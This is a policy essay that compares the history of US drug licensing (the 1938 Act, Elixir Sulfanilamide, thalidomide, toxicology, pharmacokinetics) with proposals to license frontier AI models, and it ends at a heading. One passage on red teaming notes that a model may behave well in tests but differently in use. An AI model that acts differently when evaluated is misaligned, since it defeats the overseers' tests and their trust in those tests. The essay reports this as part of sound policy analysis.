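# Drug licensing and AI evaluation: how mature the testing science must be before a regulator can license

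## What a regulator must be able to measure before it licenses

Under approval regulation, a company must test a product before selling it, and a regulator may refuse the sale based on the results. Medicines are the best-known case. In the United States, a company tests a new drug on animals and then on people, and submits the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a new drug application. The FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug. The European Medicines Agency and dozens of national regulators work in much the same way. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses a similar procedure for new aircraft designs, with ground and flight tests instead of clinical trials.

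Since 2023, scientists, AI companies and legislators have proposed licensing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, as regulators license drugs. By December 2026, the proposal was in a bill before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.

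A common objection to licensing AI models is that a regulator would have no validated tests and no trained staff to read the results. The FDA, by this argument, could draw on an established science of drug testing when the United States began to require proof that drugs work, in 1962. Whether the objection is right depends on how developed drug testing was when each drug law passed, how developed AI testing is now, and what a licensing regulator needs to measure.

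### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator both requires a firm to test before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may take that step. "Licensing" is a shorter name for the same regime. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, uses a similar definition but adds that the tests must demonstrate that the product is safe, which puts the burden of proof on the firm.

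Other kinds of regulation do not make permission depend on test results. Under a disclosure rule, a developer must report its findings but may then release the product whatever they are. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 took this approach by requiring developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government. Disclosure has stayed popular. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes an emerging consensus on rules under which developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, their written plans for managing risk.

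An audit rule brings in an outsider to check the company's work. The FRONTIER Act, as first introduced in the House in July 2026, would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when an injured person sues and a court decides whether the company must pay. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A mandatory check before release is not necessarily approval. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be assessed against standards before deployment, and Carpenter and Ezell treat that as a different mechanism from approval.

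A country can use several of these at once. A drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell a drug, has to report harmful side effects after the drug goes on sale, and can still end up in court.

The veto also gives the regulator leverage over the testing itself. The FDA can dictate how a company runs its trials because the company needs the results to get its drug to market. A company with more drugs in development also has reason to stay on good terms with the agency, since its future profits depend on later approvals. The FDA has less leverage once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 post-approval studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. The study covers only one year's approvals, and other factors may explain part of the shortfall, but it fits the idea that companies are more likely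 to meet testing requirements when the regulator can withhold approval.

The veto also raises the standard that the measurements have to meet, because the regulator must predict harm before release, and do so well enough to justify keeping a product off the market. Readers of a disclosure report can discount a weak test, and a court in a liability case looks back at a harm that has already happened. Carpenter and Ezell argue that such prediction is feasible for drugs because regulators mostly know in advance which bad outcomes to look for, and statisticians have well-understood probability models for them. For approval regulation to work, the regulator must also be able to say what counts as a new product, who makes it, and whether testing is really taking place. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI yet met all these preconditions.

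### What drug tests tell a regulator

Toxicology is the study of how substances cause harm and at what dose. Its experiments, which usually begin with animals, show which organs a drug is likely to damage and roughly what dose is too much. The liver gets particular attention because it breaks down so many drugs. Specialists can now define liver damage, measure it, and estimate how often it ends in a transplant or death.

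The dose on a label can differ greatly from the amount that reaches the tissues. Pharmacokinetics, the study of how a body absorbs, distributes, alters and removes a drug over time, relates the two. A regulator can use it to predict whether a second tablet will add to the first or replace it, and whether a patient with failing kidneys will accumulate a dangerous amount. Researchers also use it to choose a first human dose from animal results. An FDA account of the review process lists how the drug behaves in the body among the required contents of a new drug application, along with animal and human data and manufacturing details.

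Patients often recover without treatment, or feel better because they expect to, and a hopeful doctor may see improvement where there is none. The FDA's regulation *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) defines the purpose of clinical investigation as separating a drug's effect from such influences. A controlled trial does this by comparing people who receive the treatment with similar people who do not. Researchers usually assign patients to the two groups at random, so that age, severity of illness and everything else even out between them. Where possible, they also blind the trial, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received what.

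As an exception, the regulation lets researchers compare their patients with past experience when a disease has high and predictable mortality or when a drug's effect is self-evident, as with a general anaesthetic. But uncontrolled studies alone are not enough for a regulator to approve a claim that a drug works.

### Five parts of a mature testing science

Regulatory science consists of the methods, standards and trained judgement that a regulator uses to decide whether a product is safe and does what its maker claims. The term is fairly loose. The National Academies' *Building a National Framework for the Establishment of Regulatory Science* (2011) noted that no US agency had issued an official definition, and listed several different ones. The FDA's current definition, in *Focus Areas of Regulatory Science*, emphasizes developing new tools and standards for assessing products. Its examples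 include laboratory assays, animal models and reference materials.

A testing science is mature enough for licensing when it has validated methods, agreed endpoints, results that others can reproduce, a rule for making decisions from those results, and trained reviewers. A field can be much further along on one of these than on another.

Validating a method means checking that its results track what its users care about. The drug example is the randomised controlled trial. According to the FDA's regulation, its required features developed over years and are recognised by the scientific community. The nearest AI example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to draw out harmful behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell list reasons why its results can mislead: the model may have been trained on the test material, it may behave well in tests but differently in use, and testers tend to look for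 scenarios they can already imagine. Financial regulators had the last of these problems before 2008, when stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

An endpoint is the outcome a test is meant to measure, such as survival time or the rate of heart attacks in a drug trial. In its draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA prefers endpoints that describe how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". It also accepts surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters, if scientific evidence links the two. Cholesterol, for example, is a surrogate for heart attacks. Carpenter and Ezell found in 2024 that catastrophic risk from frontier AI had no well-established indicators. One candidate is uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful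 task with a model than without it. Before uplift can serve as an endpoint, someone has to decide which task to test, which people to test it on, and how much improvement is too much.

To reproduce a result, a second laboratory must test the same thing as the first. The FDA's regulation requires a company to standardise the test drug's identity, strength, purity and dosage form, and under the 2026 draft the analysis plan should be detailed enough for others to reproduce the results. An AI model is harder to standardise because a developer or customer can change its abilities through fine-tuning (further training on new material) or scaffolding (software that lets the model plan and use tools). Two laboratories that test the same model with different scaffolding may honestly report different risks.

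The regulator also needs a rule that turns results into a decision. Drug trials commonly use a one-sided significance level of 0.025, which means that a drug with no effect has at most a one-in-forty chance of passing. The FDA also has to decide how many such trials are enough. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), interprets the new draft as a shift from two trials as the default to one trial with confirmatory evidence. Statistical significance has never been enough for approval, because the FDA also considers whether the benefit is large enough to matter to patients and whether it outweighs the risks.

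For AI, *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator write a list of requirements for each model and that the developer plan an experiment to meet each one. It calls writing a specific and comprehensive list one of the major unsolved challenges. A rule that refused any model for which someone could imagine a disaster would be inadequate, and Carpenter and Ezell warn against it.

The last requirement is trained reviewers. *Electronic Submissions*, a guide to filing with the agency, lists chemists, pharmacologists, physicians, pharmacokineticists, statisticians and microbiologists on an FDA review team. According to *The review*, an archived FDA page, the physicians also advise companies on trial design and the choice of endpoints. The whole agency, which also oversees food, cosmetics and tobacco, employs about 18,000 people. The US government's testing body for AI is the Center for AI Standards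 and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a proposed pre-release check would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. The institute also counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so CAISI's staff could be far smaller than the FDA's.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether licensing can come before a mature testing science may have quite different situations in mind.

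If a legislature gives a regulator a veto before any test exists, the regulator can inspect paperwork or judge companies by their reputation, but it cannot usefully examine the product. Developers and governments already run many tests on frontier AI models, though tests for particular dangers may not exist yet. Carpenter and Ezell write of "radical uncertainty", which means facing harms that nobody has yet imagined, and no one can design a test for those.

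Tests might also exist without having been validated. The regulator then receives scores and reports but does not know how closely they track real harm. Most of the dispute over AI licensing is about this case. One argument for licensing anyway is that compulsory testing produces the data used to develop better tests. Carpenter and Ezell's account of the FDA supports this, reporting that its standards of review developed alongside pharmacology and experimental method. The argument against is that regulators could learn too late, because the most severe harms may be hard to recover from.

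A regulator might also have good tests but too few people able to judge the results. Money and training can reduce this shortage without any scientific discovery. It is likely to show up first as delays or superficial reviews.

An answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the others. If a drug law worked before the FDA had enough reviewers, that is weak evidence that an AI law would work before anyone has validated the tests.

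### What an unvalidated test does to decisions

An invented example shows why validation matters. A regulator must judge 200 products, 10 of which are dangerous, and it refuses every product its test flags. The test flags 90% of dangerous products and 10% of safe ones, so the regulator refuses 9 dangerous products and 19 safe ones, and lets 1 dangerous product through. About two-thirds of the 28 refusals are mistakes, even though the test is fairly good, because safe products far outnumber dangerous ones.

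Now suppose the test's true catch rate is 30%. It catches 3 dangerous products, lets 7 through, and still flags 19 safe ones.

The poor test leads to 22 refusals, where the better test would have led to 28. The regulator cannot tell from the number of refusals that its test is poor, because it has no independent count of the dangerous products. If 40 of the 200 products were dangerous, the poor test would also lead to 28 refusals.

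| True catch rate | Dangerous products among the 200 | Products refused | Safe products refused | Dangerous products released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 28 | 19 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 22 | 19 | 7 |
| 30% | 40 | 28 | 16 | 28 |

The top and bottom rows look identical to the regulator. To tell them apart, it would need to run the test on products it already knew were dangerous and count how many the test detects.

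The FDA reasons similarly about whether drugs work. In its 2026 draft guidance, the agency says the chance of wrongly finding a drug effective depends on the prior chance that the drug works, the trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect), and the significance level. It warns that when the prior chance is low, a single trial at the usual 0.025 level may not keep false findings rare enough. Trial designers can choose the significance level and estimate the power in advance. For an unvalidated test, nobody has a comparable figure for the catch rate, so the calculation cannot be done.

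In that position, the outcome depends largely on the default rule, which determines what happens to a product when the regulator does nothing or the evidence is unclear. Suppose the law in the invented example lets the regulator refuse a product only on proof of danger. A flag from an unvalidated test proves little, so a company could contest every refusal, and in the extreme case all 200 products would go on sale, including the 10 dangerous ones. If the law instead requires proof of safety, a pass from the same test proves equally little, so with identical test results the regulator could end up withholding all 190 safe products.

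Delay can also decide a case. The 1938 US drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to deny a drug, according to *Certified Safe*, so a slow or undecided agency in effect favoured release. Current law favours keeping a drug off the market until the applicant supplies substantial evidence that it works. The three AI bills before Congress in December 2026 differ in a similar way. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would let the government block dangerous models, and that the MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. If officials had only the power to block, a developer could release a model unless they could make a case against it, whereas under MONITOR the developer would have to wait for their approval.

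## Drug safety licensing before controlled trials, 1902 to 1961

By 1962, when Congress required proof that drugs work, the federal government had been licensing some medicines for 60 years. It began with vaccines and similar products under the Biologics Act of 1902, the earliest statute in the chronology *History of Federal Regulation*. Half a century later, the Public Health Service was still licensing vaccines, serums, antitoxins and most blood products under a separate law. Ralph Smith, then head of the FDA's New Drug Branch, noted in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* (1956) that these products were exempt from the FDA's own review. The federal government did not check other drugs before sale until 1938, and then only for safety.

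### Labels, testimonials and a private seal

Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell a medicine without showing it to any official first. Suzanne White Junod, an FDA historian, writes in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that officials could seize adulterated or misbranded drugs, and that manufacturers had to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol and opium, on the label. Many manufacturers stopped using these ingredients rather than list them.

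False promises of a cure were harder to stop. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity, but not about what it could treat. Congress responded in 1912 by banning false therapeutic claims, but only where the seller intended to defraud. In the mid-1930s the FDA used that ban against Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail that some diabetics were taking instead of insulin. The seller produced grateful letters from customers as evidence of good faith. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, so despite strong evidence of harm, the FDA had no legal power to stop Banbar's sale until the law changed in 1938.

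The American Medical Association (AMA) pressed unsuccessfully for federal review of new medicines, then set up its own Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905. The council charged manufacturers a fee to evaluate their products. AMA chemists checked the ingredients, and the council's specialists judged safety and, in a rudimentary way, whether the product did what its maker claimed. Products that passed could carry the AMA's Seal of Acceptance, and only those products could be advertised in its journal. The council also wanted clinical studies, but it had no money to pay for them and no authority from the AMA to demand them. According to Junod, it relied heavily on its members' opinions.

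Even so, Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, judge the council "strikingly successful". Disreputable sellers lost their advertising and sometimes their businesses, while the leading companies grudgingly improved their products and toned down their claims. The AMA ended the seal in 1955. Senator Estes Kefauver, who investigated the drug industry a few years later, accused the association of dropping it to gain advertising revenue. Wardell and Lasagna think the growing workload, the cost and a loss of zeal probably played a part. The council had raised standards with little more than chemistry and expert opinion because companies wanted access to the journal, but any company that could do without the journal could ignore the council.

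### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 doctors were treating streptococcal infections with sulfanilamide, a new drug that came as a tablet or powder and often had dramatic results. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee developed a liquid version after a salesman reported demand for one. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity in animals or people. In early September the company sent out 633 shipments of the product as Elixir Sulfanilamide.

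On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the AMA, which had to ask the company what the product contained. The AMA's own laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search for the remaining bottles, checking thousands of sales slips and tracking down 200 salesmen. They recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) puts the number of deaths at 105. Many of the victims were children with sore throats.

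Selling a poisonous medicine was not in itself illegal. The FDA could seize the product only because its label was false. The word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Ballentine writes that the FDA would have had no case if the company had called it a "solution".

A few simple animal experiments would have shown that the elixir was lethal, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. The science needed to prevent the disaster existed in 1937, but no law required anyone to use it.

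Some advocates of licensing AI take the episode as a model. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute calls for AI governance much like the system the United States built for drugs in 1938. The parallel is closest for dangers that developers could detect with existing tests but are not required to look for, and weaker for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

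### How the 1938 Act worked

Congress had been debating a new drug law for years, and the deaths prompted it to pass one. The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) barred companies from shipping a new drug across state lines until an application for it had taken effect. A drug was new if qualified experts did not generally recognise it as safe for the use described on its label. Drugs already on sale under the 1906 law were exempt if their labels kept the same claims about use. Under FDA regulations, an existing drug could also count as new if it had a new coating, combination, dose or route of administration.

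The application had to include full reports of the company's safety investigations, a list of ingredients, the drug's exact composition, a description of how the company made it, and the proposed label. The FDA could also ask for samples. The application took effect automatically 60 days after filing unless officials acted. They could postpone that date by written notice to as late as 180 days after filing. To refuse the drug, they had to offer the company a hearing and issue an order before the application took effect. Junod points out that the law contained no real requirement for FDA approval. The presumption was that most drugs would go on sale.

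Congress listed four grounds on which the government had to refuse an application:

- The company's reports did not include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug was safe.
- The results showed that the drug was unsafe, or did not show that it was safe.
- The manufacturing controls could not preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.
- Officials had too little information to determine whether the drug was safe.

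A company could appeal to a federal district court, but the court had to accept the government's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

The Act named no particular test, and its licensing section does not mention animal experiments or control groups. It required companies to use whatever methods were reasonably applicable at the time, so their duty could grow as toxicologists developed new methods, without another act of Congress. Officials could not refuse a drug because the company had left out a test that did not yet exist, but under the fourth ground they could refuse it if the available tests left its safety uncertain. If clinical experience or "tests by new methods" later showed that a licensed drug was unsafe, the government had to suspend its application.

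This standard was fairly demanding for a young science. A reviewer who found the evidence unconvincing could refuse the drug without proving it harmful, as long as they did so before the deadline.

### Twenty-four years of applications

*Part III* of the FDA's published history counts more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years and 13,000 by 1962. Few were for new substances. The annual figures in the FDA's *Summary of NDA Approvals & Receipts, 1938 to the present* add up to 436 new active ingredients approved from 1940 to 1961, or about 20 a year. Many of the other applications came from companies that wanted to sell a drug already on the market, or an old drug in a new form or combination.

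Smith reported what had happened to the 10,350 applications filed by the end of January 1956. The figures include veterinary medicines, and most are rounded.

| Outcome by January 1956 | Applications |
|---|---|
| Took effect | 7,365 |
| Incomplete | about 1,800 |
| Not a new drug, so no application needed | about 600 |
| Withdrawn, usually after objections about safety | about 500 |
| Still pending | 100 |

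About 71% of the applications took effect. Smith gives no figure for formal refusals, which suggests that they were rare. The FDA seems to have blocked applications mostly by finding them incomplete or by raising objections until the company withdrew. Returning an application within 60 days also kept it from taking effect automatically, according to the FDA historian John Swann in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Smith does not say how many of the incomplete applications lacked safety tests rather than something less important, so the figures do not show how many dangerous drugs the FDA stopped.

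Over time, reviewers developed expectations that the Act had not spelled out. By 1956 they usually considered animal studies necessary, especially for an ingredient new to medicine. They matched the length of the studies to the drug's intended use. A drug for arthritis or epilepsy, which a patient might take for years, needed long studies, while an anaesthetic for a single operation needed only short ones. For an ointment, they looked for evidence on skin irritation and allergic reactions. In difficult cases they consulted outside specialists, as the AMA's council had done.

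The Act did not require a drug to work, but reviewers could hardly judge a serious risk without considering the possible benefit to the patient. Smith wrote that the FDA would accept a drug known to be dangerous only if it could save or prolong life and no safer effective remedy existed. Officials also kept many worthless products for serious diseases, such as cancer and diabetes, off the market by classing them as unsafe. As the Banbar case had shown, even a harmless mixture could kill a diabetic who took it in place of insulin. The FDA had much less reason to ask whether a mild drug for a minor complaint worked.

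FDA scientists also tried to improve the tests themselves. In *Laboratory and Clinical Appraisal of New Drugs*, Van Winkle, Herwick and colleagues (1944) proposed that every new drug go through several phases of laboratory and clinical investigation. The details would vary with the drug, but each investigation should follow a general plan that gave a thorough understanding of the drug's usefulness and toxicity. They complained that the evidence for manufacturers' claims was too often inadequate. According to Junod, their outline also covered experimental design, the proper conduct of clinical trials and data analysis.

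The AMA's journal published the outline as a report of the AMA's council, with a disclaimer that it was "offered as an objective, a pattern, and not a regulation". Junod writes that the FDA had no authority under the 1938 Act to require standardised clinical trials. The FDA's scientists could describe good testing 18 years before the 1962 law, but companies were free to ignore their advice.

### What the review caught and what it missed

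After 1938, a company could no longer legally sell a new mixture after checking only its taste and smell, as Massengill had. Smith reported that companies were investigating new drugs more thoroughly than ever and controlling their manufacturing more strictly, and gave the licensing procedure part of the credit. But Smith ran the system, and offered no estimate of the injuries it had prevented. Smith also conceded that most new drugs would probably have been safe without government control, so the case for the system was that it prevented rare injuries.

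The evidence from patients was much weaker than that from animals. William Goodrich, a former FDA chief counsel, later recalled that the applications of those years contained "a bunch of testimonials". A company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians, and one would write back, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." Banbar's seller had relied on much the same kind of evidence in court.

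A letter like that could reveal only harms that were common and quick to appear. If a drug seriously injures one patient in ten, there is a 43% chance that eight patients will all escape injury. If it injures one in a hundred, the chance is 92%. The letter also could not show that the drug worked, because it had no comparison group. A later review found that many of the drugs licensed in this period were ineffective.

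Junod concludes that disasters expanded the FDA's legal authority while the methods for judging safety and efficacy "did not accelerate in tandem". American law had only recently come to accept clinical experiments. As late as 1934, state courts held doctors to accepted methods of treatment, so a doctor who experimented risked a malpractice claim. In 1935 Michigan's supreme court allowed experiments that did not depart too far from normal practice, if the patient consented. The results of the British streptomycin trial, which assigned patients at random, appeared in 1948, ten years after the 1938 Act.

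Wardell and Lasagna describe drug controls as developing somewhat behind medical science. Their account fits toxicology, since animal tests that would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was toxic existed before any law required them. Junod's opposite account fits clinical testing in 1938, when the FDA gained a veto before researchers had settled how to run a trial. Junod writes that by the early 1960s, pharmacologists and officials at the National Institutes of Health had come to know more than the FDA about running good trials.

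The review also did little about harm that appeared after a drug went on sale. Smith regarded ordinary use as a more severe test than supervised studies, but the FDA depended on physicians to report bad reactions voluntarily. *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions* (Nachlis, 2018) documents the agency's weaker control over drugs already on sale, using the tranquillisers, sedatives and stimulants that became popular in the mid-twentieth century. Between a sixth and a quarter of Americans used these drugs in any given year, and officials tried repeatedly from the 1940s onwards to restrict them, with little success. According to the FDA's history, amphetamine and barbiturate abuse took up more of the agency's regulatory effort from the 1940s to the 1960s than all other drug problems combined.

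Patients could also receive a drug before the FDA had reviewed it. The Act exempted drugs intended solely for investigation by qualified experts. At first, the company only had to obtain a signed statement from each expert confirming adequate facilities and promising to keep the drug under the expert's own direction. The FDA did not use its authority over investigational drugs to regulate clinical trials until 1961. Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist, told Kefauver's Senate hearings that this lack of regulation was "shocking", and condemned the practice of skipping animal toxicity tests to save time and money. Thalidomide reached thousands of American patients as investigational samples, although the FDA never allowed its application to take effect.

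## What drug testing could and could not do in 1962

Drug testing was only partly an established science in October 1962, when Congress began to require proof that drugs work. Toxicologists had been measuring lethal doses for 35 years. Pharmacokinetic equations existed, but companies' applications included hardly any pharmacokinetics. The randomised trial was 14 years old. The FDA's Robert Temple says in Quality Digest's *The Advancement of Controlled Clinical Trials* (2008) that most people did not know how to run a controlled trial.

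Leading researchers also knew much more than the doctors who tested drugs for companies, so the field can look mature or primitive depending on whose knowledge a historian describes.

### Poison tests in animals

In 1927 the British pharmacologist John William Trevan proposed measuring a substance's toxicity by the dose that kills half of a group of animals, now called the LD50. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who joined the FDA in August 1960, explained the choice of half in recollections that the FDA later published. In any group, a few animals are very resistant and a few very sensitive, so the dose that kills every animal and the smallest dose that kills any depend mostly on those few. The dose that kills half depends on them much less, so another laboratory is more likely to get a similar figure.

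By 1960 applications usually reported single-dose tests in rats, mice or dogs. Companies also gave animals the drug over a long period at several doses, at least one high enough to do harm. Liver damage in animals at a high dose alerted doctors to watch for liver trouble in people, but it did not rule out the drug, because people might need far less of it.

FDA scientists had meanwhile written down how to judge such results. In 1949 the agency published procedures, which toxicologists called the "black book", for appraising the toxicity of chemicals in food. They were the FDA's first guidance to industry, according to *Food and drug administration’s critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*. Five years later two FDA toxicologists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, defended a hundredfold margin of safety, under which people should consume no more than a hundredth of the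 largest dose that did animals no harm. If rats tolerated 200 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people would be 2 milligrams per kilogram, or 120 milligrams a day for a person weighing 60 kilograms. Toxicologists usually explain the hundred as a factor of ten because people may be more sensitive than the animals, multiplied by another ten because some people may be more sensitive than others.

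Toxicologists could use that rule for food additives, which don't need to affect the body, but reviewers could not simply apply it to drugs. A medicine must have an effect, and for many useful drugs the effective dose is far more than a hundredth of the harmful one.

No law required companies to test drugs on animals before giving them to people. Reviewers could ask for animal studies, including autopsies, as part of the safety review, but by then doctors had already tried the drug on patients. The FDA proposed to close this gap only in August 1962. Its notice, which Junod cites, called for reports of preclinical tests, including animal tests, "adequate to justify proposed clinical testing". A few years later, a fairly standard set of animal studies was in place. By the 1970s, a drug for long-term use generally required lifetime studies in two species. In 1962 the individual methods were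 sound and familiar, but companies and reviewers had not yet settled which tests every drug should undergo.

Routine drug testing did not include tests for birth defects. Kelsey described concern about drugs and the unborn child as "really a new thing" at the time, though a few warnings had appeared. Some women given hormones because they were at risk of miscarriage had daughters born with masculine features. A 1960 article reviewed what researchers knew about how drugs affect the fetus and the newborn. Kelsey had studied quinine and embryos earlier in her career, so she was more alert to the question than most reviewers would have been.

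### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sedative in the second half of the 1950s, and doctors also found it useful for morning sickness. It was soon on sale in more than 40 countries. Its American licensee, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the FDA on 12 September 1960. Kelsey had been at the agency for about six weeks, and her supervisors gave her the file because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

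Thalidomide looked excellent in the animal tests of the day because animals could swallow large doses without ill effects. Merrell argued that it was safer than barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, because a patient could hardly commit suicide with it. But Jiro Oyama, the FDA pharmacologist on the case, pointed out that animals absorbed it very poorly. A drug that mostly stays in the gut will seem harmless at almost any dose, and that result is weak evidence that it is safe for a person who absorbs more of it.

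The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and found mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original studies. Kelsey objected to the clinical evidence. The file had reports from about 30 doctors, but many were closer to testimonials than to studies, and Merrell's claims went well beyond them. All three reviewers found deficiencies, so the application did not take effect. Merrell sent more material, which the reviewers also found deficient.

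In early 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, describing patients who had developed peripheral neuritis after taking thalidomide for some time. The condition, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, was sometimes severe and possibly permanent. European doctors and manufacturers already knew of the problem, but the FDA did not. Kelsey asked Merrell for more proof of safety, and then for a survey of every American investigator who had given patients the drug for a prolonged period. The survey found several cases. On 25 May she wrote to Merrell that it had apparently known of the nerve damage and had not disclosed it forthrightly.

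The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy, because the drug could injure an adult in three or four months and a fetus might be exposed for up to nine. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy, to make mothers more comfortable. Kelsey wanted evidence from women who had taken it throughout pregnancy, and at a meeting in September 1961 the FDA indicated that some case histories would help. Merrell was unwilling to run a study but offered to warn on the label that the drug's effects in pregnancy were unknown.

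On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey recalled being very surprised. She said her objections had been theoretical and rested on the absence of evidence that the drug was safe. She had not been thinking "in terms of absent arms or legs necessarily".

The usual tests would not have predicted those injuries. Thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, according to *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, an article that argues against relying on animal tests. George Somers, a pharmacologist at the drug's British distributor, did report similar deformities in rabbits in 1962, so a well-chosen animal test could have given a warning. But a company following normal practice in 1960 would probably have used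 rats or mice, if it had tested pregnant animals at all.

A better clinical trial of thalidomide, a sleeping pill, would not have helped much to reveal its harm to fetuses. Healy (2013), in *The Tragedy of Lou Lasagna*, writes that Lasagna, perhaps the best-known American advocate of controlled trials, ran a placebo-controlled trial of thalidomide and found it effective and safe. When the FDA held the drug up in 1961, Lasagna lobbied the agency on Merrell's behalf. Healy, a psychiatrist and critic of the drug industry, also claims that no other drug had until then been through a placebo-controlled trial before marketing, which may be too strong. A trial of a sedative compares how well patients sleep and how they feel the next day. It would reveal harm to a fetus only if some of the patients were in early pregnancy and the researchers followed them until they gave birth.

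Even doctors who were looking for the cause of the deformities went wrong because they lacked a good comparison group. Kelsey described how a German researcher, H. Weicker, suspected thalidomide and asked American medical centres whether they had seen an increase in deformities. Only one had, in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based. Weicker believed that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, so the lack of cases elsewhere seemed to clear the drug. In fact most American women had never had access to it, so he had mistaken a nearly unexposed control group for an exposed one.

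WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the German toll at more than 2,500 babies and the American toll at 17. In about half of the American cases, the mother had obtained the drug overseas. Kelsey did not regard 17 as a full count, because it left out miscarriages and stillbirths and many doctors had handed out the pills casually. Merrell had given the FDA the names of 30 or 40 investigators, but in April 1962 it supplied a list of more than 1,000 doctors. The distribution was nominally for research but produced very little, since the company had told many of the doctors that the drug was about to reach the market and that they need not bother much with records.

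The FDA kept thalidomide off the market without a test that could identify its worst danger. The 1938 law let officials refuse a drug when its safety was uncertain, and Kelsey knew enough pharmacology to see what Merrell had not shown. The 14-month delay mattered as much as the reasoning, because in that time families in Germany and elsewhere suffered the harm that revealed the danger. If Merrell had quickly provided good data on nerve damage, the FDA might well have let the drug go on sale with a pregnancy warning, which would have done little to protect women who took it before they knew they were pregnant.

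### How much of a drug reaches the blood

Oyama's question about absorption belongs to pharmacokinetics, and the theory of that field existed well before the efficacy law. In 1937, the Swedish physiologist Torsten Teorell published a mathematical account of how substances move between the blood and the tissues. The German paediatrician Friedrich Hartmut Dost gave the field its name in *Der Blutspiegel* ("The Blood Level") in 1953.

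A simple case shows what it could offer. Suppose the body removes a fixed share of a drug every hour, so that the amount in the blood halves every *t* hours, and a patient takes the same dose every *T* hours. The amount left just after each dose eventually settles at this multiple of the amount after the first dose:

1 / (1 − 2^(−*T*/*t*))

For a pill taken once every 24 hours, a half-life of 6 hours gives a multiple of about 1.07, because each dose is almost gone before the next. A half-life of 24 hours gives 2, and one of 72 hours gives nearly 5. A researcher who knew only the effects of a single dose would badly underestimate how much of the third drug a patient would have in their body after a few weeks. To use the formula, researchers have to measure the drug's concentration in blood at several times after a dose, in people as well as in animals.

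Companies do not seem to have routinely studied how the body absorbed and removed a drug. Kelsey described an application in 1960 as having three parts (the chemistry, the animal studies and the clinical reports) and mentioned no separate study of absorption or removal. Doctors were already seeing that this gap could harm patients. The antibiotic chloramphenicol proved especially toxic to very small babies because their livers could not break it down as an adult's could. Around 1960, FDA paediatricians were working on guidelines for such cases, with a warning to "bear in mind the child is not a small adult".

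No general FDA rule required pharmacokinetic data before the 1962 law. In 1977, 15 years after the law and 40 years after Teorell's papers, the agency issued regulations on bioavailability, which is how much of a drug reaches its site of action and how quickly. The licensing system had operated for decades without one of the sciences that people now treat as its foundation. This made it more dangerous, because reviewers had to guess at exposures that a few blood samples might have shown.

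### The controlled trial before and after streptomycin

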